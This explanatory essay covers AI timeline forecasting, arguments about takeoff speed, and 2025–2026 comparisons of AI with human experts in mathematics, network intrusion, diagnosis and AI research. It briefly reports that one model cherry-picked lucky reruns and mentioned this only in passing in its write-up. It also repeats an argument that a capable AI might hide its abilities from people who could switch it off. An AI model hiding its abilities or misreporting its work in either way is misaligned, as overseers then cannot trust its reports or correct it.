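Computing power is fairly easy to project, but it has been a poor guide to when general AI will arrive. Forecasts based on the same hardware trend could differ by a decade or more because nobody knew how much computing power a given ability requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews forecasts of when machines will match the estimated computing power of the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level general AI in 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning in about 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, and allowed for better algorithms.

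Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed progress in computer chess in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018. He noted that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line since the 1980s, although hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He saw this as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence will explode. But chess programs surpassed every human player while improving at this steady rate, so AI can overtake people without any acceleration in its abilities.

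Felten's other example, health, gives less reason to expect the pattern to spread. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold, and researchers use it to find drugs and evaluate treatments, but he compares the resulting improvement in health to a savings account paying 1% interest. Health depends on much besides computation, so extra computing power doesn't improve it as directly as it improves a chess program's moves.

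### How wide the human range is

The best-known argument for a narrow human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end, and a long stretch to the right for minds that don't exist yet. He places the idiot and Einstein at almost the same point because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both in design.

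The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He added that people may overlook AI's progress while it is still below human level, because all systems below that level look equally stupid to them. One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, objected that this explains how people might mistake fast progress for slow progress, but gives no reason to expect fast progress.

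Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the inference from similar brains altogether. Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An inventor whose own first car has just reached two miles an hour should not expect it to become a rocket soon. Repairing a broken rocket car takes an afternoon because someone has already done the design work, but designing one from scratch could take centuries. Much of the variation in human intelligence may likewise come from harmful mutations, which damage a good design to varying degrees. People's abilities would then vary however hard the design was to improve.

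Grace's argument removes a reason to believe that the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. The evidence that it is wide comes from the decades that programs took to get from beginner to champion level in chess, checkers and Go. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds some evidence from outside games. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, but AI Impacts guesses that getting from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade. AI Impacts also warns that most of its well-documented cases are board games, which may not be typical.

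The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing and cited Go as an example of it, until he saw Grace's data. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to explain why the human range is so wide. He suggested that human brains may have evolved for other purposes and play chess so inefficiently that some people play almost as badly as possible. But this explanation fails for driving, which relies on abilities our ancestors also used, such as recognising objects and moving among them. Alexander's impression at the time was that self-driving cars had nonetheless been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

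He also considered that humans might be so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that improved at a constant pace would then spend most of its time within the human range. But evolution produced humans from apes quite quickly, so Alexander thought a range this wide would also suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

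Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of an idiot to that of Einstein. He points out that this period is about five years, or less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. That is far longer than the days or weeks some of his early readers expected, but much shorter than the 49 years chess programs needed.

These figures all measure the progress of a whole field. A single system can be much faster. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in a few hours of training. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, a forum post, does not count this as a fast crossing, because programs had reached the level of a poor human player decades earlier. But it allows that those few hours may be more relevant to predicting how fast future systems will pass humans, which would be true if a new method could exceed human ability from its first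 full training run. AlphaZero depended on hardware and techniques that did not exist in 1957, so its few hours of training followed decades of other people's work.

### How far the ceiling lies above humans

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) is a short story about chess that argues for a high ceiling on ability. A small-town amateur named Mr. Humman believes he has reached the "top tier", where players differ in style but none is really better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman named Tessa tells him that those odds would require a rating of 2330, which he does not have. The master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman does not see the defeat coming until near the end, so he attributes it to luck and concedes only that the master is faster.

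Humman then uses the same reasoning to dismiss superintelligence, saying that once a species has language and abstract thought, there is nothing higher to reach. Tessa replies that arguments of this kind would also prove that a human cannot be smarter than a squirrel. She points out that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of the human brain, which also has to run on about 20 watts, while a computer the size of a large building has neither limit.

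The story makes a good case that weaker players cannot see how much better play can get. But room for much better play does not imply that AI will pass through the human range quickly, and chess fits poorly with the view that this range is narrow. The visiting master is far better than Humman, yet Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 482 points higher than the master's. At their historical pace, programs needed about 11 years to gain that many points.

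Tessa also defends ranking players on a single scale, as Elo ratings do. This works for most chess players, but the attacks on KataGo show that it can fail badly even within one game. It is even less certain to work for general intelligence, where a system may be superhuman at one part of a job and hopeless at another.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years. He calculated that a player who makes a mistake on only 1% of moves is within about 200 rating points of perfect play, and he cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. Ratings have kept rising since then, partly because testers now start games from unbalanced positions.

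Even if ratings could go no higher than 3600, that limit would be about 700 points above the best human, so programs had ample room to pass the champions. Other tasks leave less room for improvement. If an expert already gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, AI can match the expert and work faster or more cheaply, but it can hardly be more accurate.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

The inference also assumes that ability rises smoothly enough for a forecaster to extend the trend. In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defends this assumption by arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. He adds that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already change the world a great deal.

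Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, or about 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years would take 19% growth a year, so even the gradual scenario would be an economic upheaval. Christiano gave the faster scenario a probability of about a third.

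Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers did not enlarge an earlier aeroplane that almost worked, and a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not. His main example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled, as it had from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, but only the later increase led to language, mathematics and eventually spaceships.

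Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a simple change could produce a huge improvement in those abilities. AI companies do look for such improvements because they can sell them, so they are unlikely to leave an easy tenfold gain unused. Checkers fits his account fairly well, because programs improved quickly once researchers stopped neglecting the game.

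Christiano and Yudkowsky both find support in games, Christiano in chess, where ratings rose gradually, and Yudkowsky in AlphaGo. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten grants that AlphaGo probably improved steadily inside DeepMind, but says that to everyone else it arrived all at once. The same reader complains that after any event, someone can find a measure on which progress was a straight line. Steady progress that only one company can see is a serious problem for forecasters because it gives nobody else any warning.

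Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why the economy might show little sign of AI's progress before AI became dangerous. Governments could delay the use of technologies such as self-driving cars for years, and a capable AI might hide its abilities from people who would switch it off. Neither affected chess, where anyone could run a tournament and a program gained nothing by losing on purpose.

### What games offer that other work often lacks

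Chess and Go have fixed rules and clear results, and both players can see the whole board. A program can also play itself millions of times without waiting for anything in the physical world. Programs have also beaten top players at games that lack some of these features. Backgammon involves chance, poker players hide their cards, and StarCraft players see only part of the map. So AI can succeed without complete information or a predictable opponent, though it probably needs a clear measure of success and a way to practise quickly.

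TD-Gammon learned backgammon from about 1.5 million games against itself. If each attempt at a task took a day, a system that made 1.5 million attempts one after another would need about 4,100 years. Running many attempts at once or using a good simulation would help, but no one can yet simulate the effect of a new drug on a patient or of a new law on a country as exactly as a computer can simulate backgammon.

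*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* extends this point to markets. Customers and competitors have preferences that nobody knows in advance, so in most fields other than coding, the data needed to train AI will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If a laboratory improved its AI against its own tests, the higher scores would not carry over to the outside world.

If this is right, fields that resemble games, such as mathematics and programming, should follow the pattern first. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and programmers can run automatic tests on their code thousands of times a day. Teaching, management and diplomacy resemble games least, because results take months or years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

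A game can also be a misleading test of a broader ability. According to Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, early researchers wanted to know whether a computer could reason like a human, and they chose chess because it seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score. But a mechanical search with some rules for evaluating positions turned out to be enough. A program that outperforms the best humans on a convenient test may therefore still be well behind them at the work the test was meant to represent.

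### When AI helps to build its successors

AI could improve much faster in the future than it has in the past, because a better AI can help design the next one, whereas a better chess program doesn't make chess programmers more productive. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom describes the speed of the process as a ratio:

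rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance may be low around human level. For example, a system that could read well might quickly learn from the whole internet, and its owners could buy it much more hardware. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objects that developers would have used these resources before the system reached human level. The system would have learned to read by reading much of the internet, and anyone who could improve it with cheap hardware would have done so.

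Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the central question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by using its improved abilities on itself. He illustrates it with Moore's law. Engineers take a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip. If they thought a million times faster and the doubling time shrank in proportion, it would be 47 seconds. In practice, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for factories and experiments, so the slowest physical step would set the pace.

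Felten doubts that the returns are large enough for an explosion. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvements in the designer's intelligence yield only linear improvements in its designs. He expresses this by letting intelligence I grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt ∝ log I

If the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, intelligence at time T grows roughly like T log T. When intelligence rises from 10 to 10,000, its base-10 logarithm rises from 1 to 4, so a designer a thousand times as intelligent makes progress only four times as fast.

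A simple model shows how much the pace of AI progress depends on the returns to research. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

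| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 3 years |

With r = 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every year. Felten's equation gives slightly faster growth. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and a modest error in estimating r can change the forecast from a few years to a few decades.

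Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* tries to estimate the returns from past data. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software probably improved faster than effort grew, which corresponds to r above 1. Forethought concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. In the simple model, this would require the first doubling to take much less than a year. If it took a month, a 1,000-fold gain with r = 1.2 would take about six months.

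This estimate is based on a period when researchers had more computers for experiments each year. If experiments are the bottleneck, doubling the number of AI systems doing research on the same computers could add much less than doubling the number of human researchers did in the past. Forethought itself lists fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles. Returns could also fall as software approaches its limits, much as halving a game program's mistakes gains fewer points near perfect play. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more generally that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported.

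Christiano accepts the feedback but expects it to build up gradually, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Tom Davidson's model of computing power and automation gives a similar picture, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. Alexander compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

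Other specialists remain divided over AI's growing role in research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some observers see this role as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, says that if trends continue, AI agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. It also notes that in some economic models, many years of progress would then happen within months.

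Chess gives little guidance on how fast AI would improve once it did most AI research, because chess programs gained their steady 43 rating points a year through the work of human programmers and chip designers, whose own abilities hardly changed. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, AI could cross the upper part of the human range in research ability faster than it crossed the lower part.

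### How the choice of scale changes the picture

The same progress can look steady, sudden or disappointing depending on the measure. The next table shows a hypothetical AI system doing a job in which humans make the wrong decision 5% of the time. The system's error rate halves every two years. The rating column converts its share of correct decisions into Elo points, as if each decision were a game against an opponent. The last column shows how many mistakes per 100 decisions an employer avoids by switching to the AI once it makes fewer mistakes than humans.

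| Year | Error rate | Rating | Ten decisions in a row correct | Mistakes avoided per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 241 | 11% | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 382 | 35% | 0 |
| 6 | 5% | 512 | 60% | 0 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 636 | 78% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.25% | 759 | 88% | 3.8 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 881 | 94% | 4.4 |

The rating rises fairly steadily, while the error rate falls by 20 percentage points in the first two years and by less than one point in the last two. The employer gains nothing for six years, then gets half of the maximum possible benefit in the next two.

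The last column follows a model in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, where Felten shows that a smoothly falling error rate can look like a single step in economic value. He takes this as a sign that the benefits soon level off. But the model leaves out price. An AI that makes twice as many mistakes as a human but costs a hundredth as much may be useful well before it matches human accuracy, which would make the step more gradual.

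Jobs with many steps require higher accuracy on each step. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, considers a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because the chance of completing several such tasks in a row falls sharply. For three tasks, the chance is 12.5%, compared with 51% if the success rate on each is 80%.

Even progress in chess can look linear or exponential, depending on the rating scale. Felten describes an alternative scale, ExpElo, which raises a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating and predicts the same game results. If ExpElo is set to double whenever a player's odds of winning double, a gain of 43 Elo points a year becomes growth of 28% a year, and half of the improvement from 1957 to 2006 falls in the last three years. Felten prefers ordinary Elo because chess players were using it to divide themselves into evenly spaced classes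 long before the debate about AI.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale like Elo exists for AI as a whole. Elo works for games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. Beating other systems more often on mathematics questions does not measure how much a system has improved at mathematics. Scores can usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes the same criticism of people who look for accelerations in test scores that have no natural unit.

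One of Lewis's examples is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the share of test tasks that models complete has risen roughly in a straight line. The time horizon doubles each time that share rises by six percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a human needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder.

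The scale used to measure ability affects whether the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks small and whether progress seems to be speeding up, but it does not affect the year in which a program starts to beat the champion. A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by predicting when an observable event will happen, such as an AI system first outperforming most specialists at a particular job.

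## How quickly general AI systems have passed human experts

Chess has ratings and champions, so anyone can check when programs overtook the best players. Medicine, security and research have neither, so the date when AI passed human experts depends on which people are tested, on what tasks and with what help. These choices can move the date by years. The next table lists a comparison for each of six fields.

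| Field | Human baseline | When AI matched it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One trained annotator | 2015? | Later tests put humans ahead again |
| Mathematics | Gold medal in a contest for school students | July 2025 | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 |
| Network intrusion | None | Unknown | Models solved the hardest test network on first use |
| Diagnosis | Doctors working on simulated cases | By June 2025 | AI was still far ahead in October 2026 |
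| AI research | One published human method | Not by October 2026 | Newer models also fell short |
| Software tasks | Time that skilled professionals need | No single date | Tasks of about a work week by late 2026 |

### Image classification

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and from 2010 programs competed each year to name what was in them. A program got a picture right if any of its five guesses matched the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) compares the programs with two human standards. Five people who tried the task without training got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories got 94.9% of 1,500 pictures right.

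The best program of 2010 was wrong 28.2% of the time, slightly more often than the worst of the five untrained people. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet lowered the error rate to 15.3%, better than the median untrained person, and in 2015 another network reached 4.5%. Programs took about five years to cross the whole measured range. They went from untrained to trained human level in three years, after at least 14 years of earlier work. Chess programs were far slower and needed decades, but the range measured here is much narrower. It runs from people with no practice to one person who practised for a while, at a task nobody does competitively.

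AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet, which looked like a sudden leap at the time, did not put the field more than ten years ahead of trend. The trend was based on only two years of competition results, so the analysis could hardly have detected a smaller jump.

The point at which image recognition models passed humans is the least certain part of this history. The annotator's 5.1% error rate is based on 1,500 pictures and has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so a model's 4.5% is not clearly better. Many of the human mistakes also came from not knowing the name of a dog breed, rather than from failing to see the dog. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that accepted several correct labels per picture and separated fine distinctions from coarse ones. In that study,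 the median human scored 99% and the best model 95%. In January 2024, AIhub reported that people still outperformed recognition models in real applications, although the models did well on the standard test sets.

The date given for "superhuman" image recognition came from a single test, and it did not hold up when researchers marked the answers more carefully. Chess results don't have this problem, because both players agree on what counts as checkmate.

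### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest of six hard problems for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In July 2025, a system from Google DeepMind and another from OpenAI each scored 35, the minimum for gold that year, though a few students scored higher.

Fourteen months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation offered $1 million each in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's report *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. In November, AI was also used to prove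 the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

AI went from the level of an olympiad medallist to beyond that of a leading research mathematician in little more than a year, if the two can be placed on a single scale of mathematical ability. That is less time than Go programs took to go from needing four handicap stones to beating the top-ranked player. It isn't obvious that a single scale is appropriate, because an olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find in an afternoon, while a research problem may have no short solution, and someone good at one can be mediocre at the other.

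No human had solved these open problems despite decades of trying, so AI did better on them than the entire profession, a stronger result than beating one champion. But a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. An equivalent of the expected score in chess would compare the share of open problems that AI solves from a list drawn up beforehand with the share that mathematicians solve in the same time.

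Separating AI's contribution from people's is harder still. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the harder version of the result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Tournament rules keep chess players from consulting engines, but the strongest mathematical work of 2026 came partly from people and programs working together, so it does not allow a clear comparison between them.

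AI's progress has been uneven even within mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) covers the search for elliptic curves of high rank, a measure of how many independent rational solutions a curve has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The question behind the search, whether ranks have an upper limit, is still open, as are several of the seven prize problems, including P versus NP. AI has passed mathematicians at some kinds of problems, but the evidence doesn't show that it has done so at all kinds.

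### Network intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can take control of them unaided. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route on their own.

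*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

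Models went from no successes to no failures within one generation, but this doesn't establish that the crossing was extremely short. A pass-or-fail test with many steps produces such a jump even when ability rises steadily, because a model must get nearly every step right to pass. The test also saturated immediately. By the calculation used for the lower limit on Logistello's lead over Murakami, 12 successes in 12 runs show only that the true success rate is at least about 78%. The two successful models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

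Separate tests by the security company Irregular gave less consistent results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several groups of tasks. The last column of the next table converts each change in success rate into Elo points, treating each task as an opponent.

| Group of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
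| Real software and hardware, easy | 14% | 63% | 408 |
| Real software and hardware, medium | 15% | 30% | 154 |
| Real software and hardware, hard | 17% | 39% | 198 |
| Real software and hardware, elite | 0% | 0% | Not measurable |
| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 236 |

The same upgrade added between 154 and 408 points, depending on the test, and made no measurable difference on the hardest tasks. A chess engine's gain also varies with its opponents, but rarely this much. So a single number probably can't describe a model's intrusion skill, and a model can look superhuman on one test and incapable on another.

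All of these figures compare models with one another. Intrusion specialists have no world champion and no ratings, so nobody can say whether GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly worse than the best of them or far better. The test conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Models that can break into an undefended network may still do badly against active defenders. AISI's trends report, published before Zero Energy, listed active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms among the things its networks lacked.

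The results do show rapid progress. Repeated success on a hardened network came eight months after the first success on a weak one, and the people who built the harder test were surprised.

### Diagnosis

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians (about a fifth). The comparison used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The article's subheading raises the question of whether the system was finding "zebras" (rare diseases) rather than recognising "horses" (common ones). The journal tends to publish rare cases.

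Microsoft's next study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and summarized in the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, answers part of this objection. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the same journal, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

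The system's accuracy on the journal's cases hardly changed between the two studies, while the doctors' nearly doubled. The studies used different physicians, so this comparison is loose, but access to reference materials probably explains part of the rise. The human baseline in diagnosis therefore depends heavily on what doctors are allowed to use. A team of specialists, each taking the cases in their own field, would probably score higher still. Generalists are a sensible standard for a clinic that employs them, but they don't represent the best human performance in medicine as Kasparov did in chess.

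The lead shrank from 47 percentage points on the hard cases to a still large 33 on the typical ones, which fits the idea that a system with very broad knowledge has its biggest advantage with rare diseases. In both studies, however, a written record took the patient's place and supplied accurate answers to questions. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and doctors also learn from physical examinations.

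Nobody recorded when AI matched human experts, so we can't say whether passing them took months or years. AI was already far ahead in the first large comparison, much as Logistello was when it played Murakami.

### AI research

The best evidence of a field in which AI had not passed human experts by the autumn of 2026 comes from AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to rediscover a recent advance, a training method published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Epoch gave each one 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

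GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the fact that the model's method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

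The human standard in this test is very high because Epoch compared the models with a method that had worked well enough to publish, not with what a typical researcher would produce from the same starting point. Most human research projects don't yield an advance of that size either. The test shows that the models could not match a good human result on demand. To place them within the human range, Epoch would have to give a group of researchers the same task and computing budget.

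In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may prefer an answer that resembles their own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter post about the study, argues that agents have made their progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that such tasks are only part of research.

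Other tests gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

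AI already speeds up research a good deal when people direct it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The study was a pilot, and it measured a script's running time, which a computer can check.

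METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It mainly found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It also found that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

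These results are compatible. A laboratory can work much faster by delegating the engineering to an AI, even if the AI would fail at the whole problem on its own. Partial ability brings no such benefit in a game, because a chess program that plays brilliant openings but poor endgames still loses.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon comes closest to a common scale for AI's progress on practical work. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists time horizons up to early 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest.

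| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer tasks. Faisal gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

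The scale uses humans to measure how hard tasks are, not as opponents, so no point on it marks where AI matches them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals start without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the project would often finish sooner. A model's success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance at each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it always succeeded at a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

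Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the human times might justify cutting the leading models' horizons by 30%, but could not rule out anything between no cut and 60%. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is fairly reassuring for forecasters, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the latest pace would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

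Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. The jump from 4 to 40 minutes between 2023 and 2024 therefore needed much less improvement than the jump from 40 minutes to 6 hours the following year, although both were about tenfold. If so, progress has accelerated somewhat, even though the line on METR's chart is steady.

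The more serious doubt is whether the horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal work followed the same trend with a delay, the delay would be 18 or 19 months. Naam argues that it doesn't follow the trend, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the chart-based estimate between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but a widening gap would make the chart less reliable for predicting when AI will take over whole jobs.

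METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, with less reliable data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons varied widely. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so AI would pass human standards in different fields many years apart even if every field improved at the same rate.

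### How fast the inputs are growing

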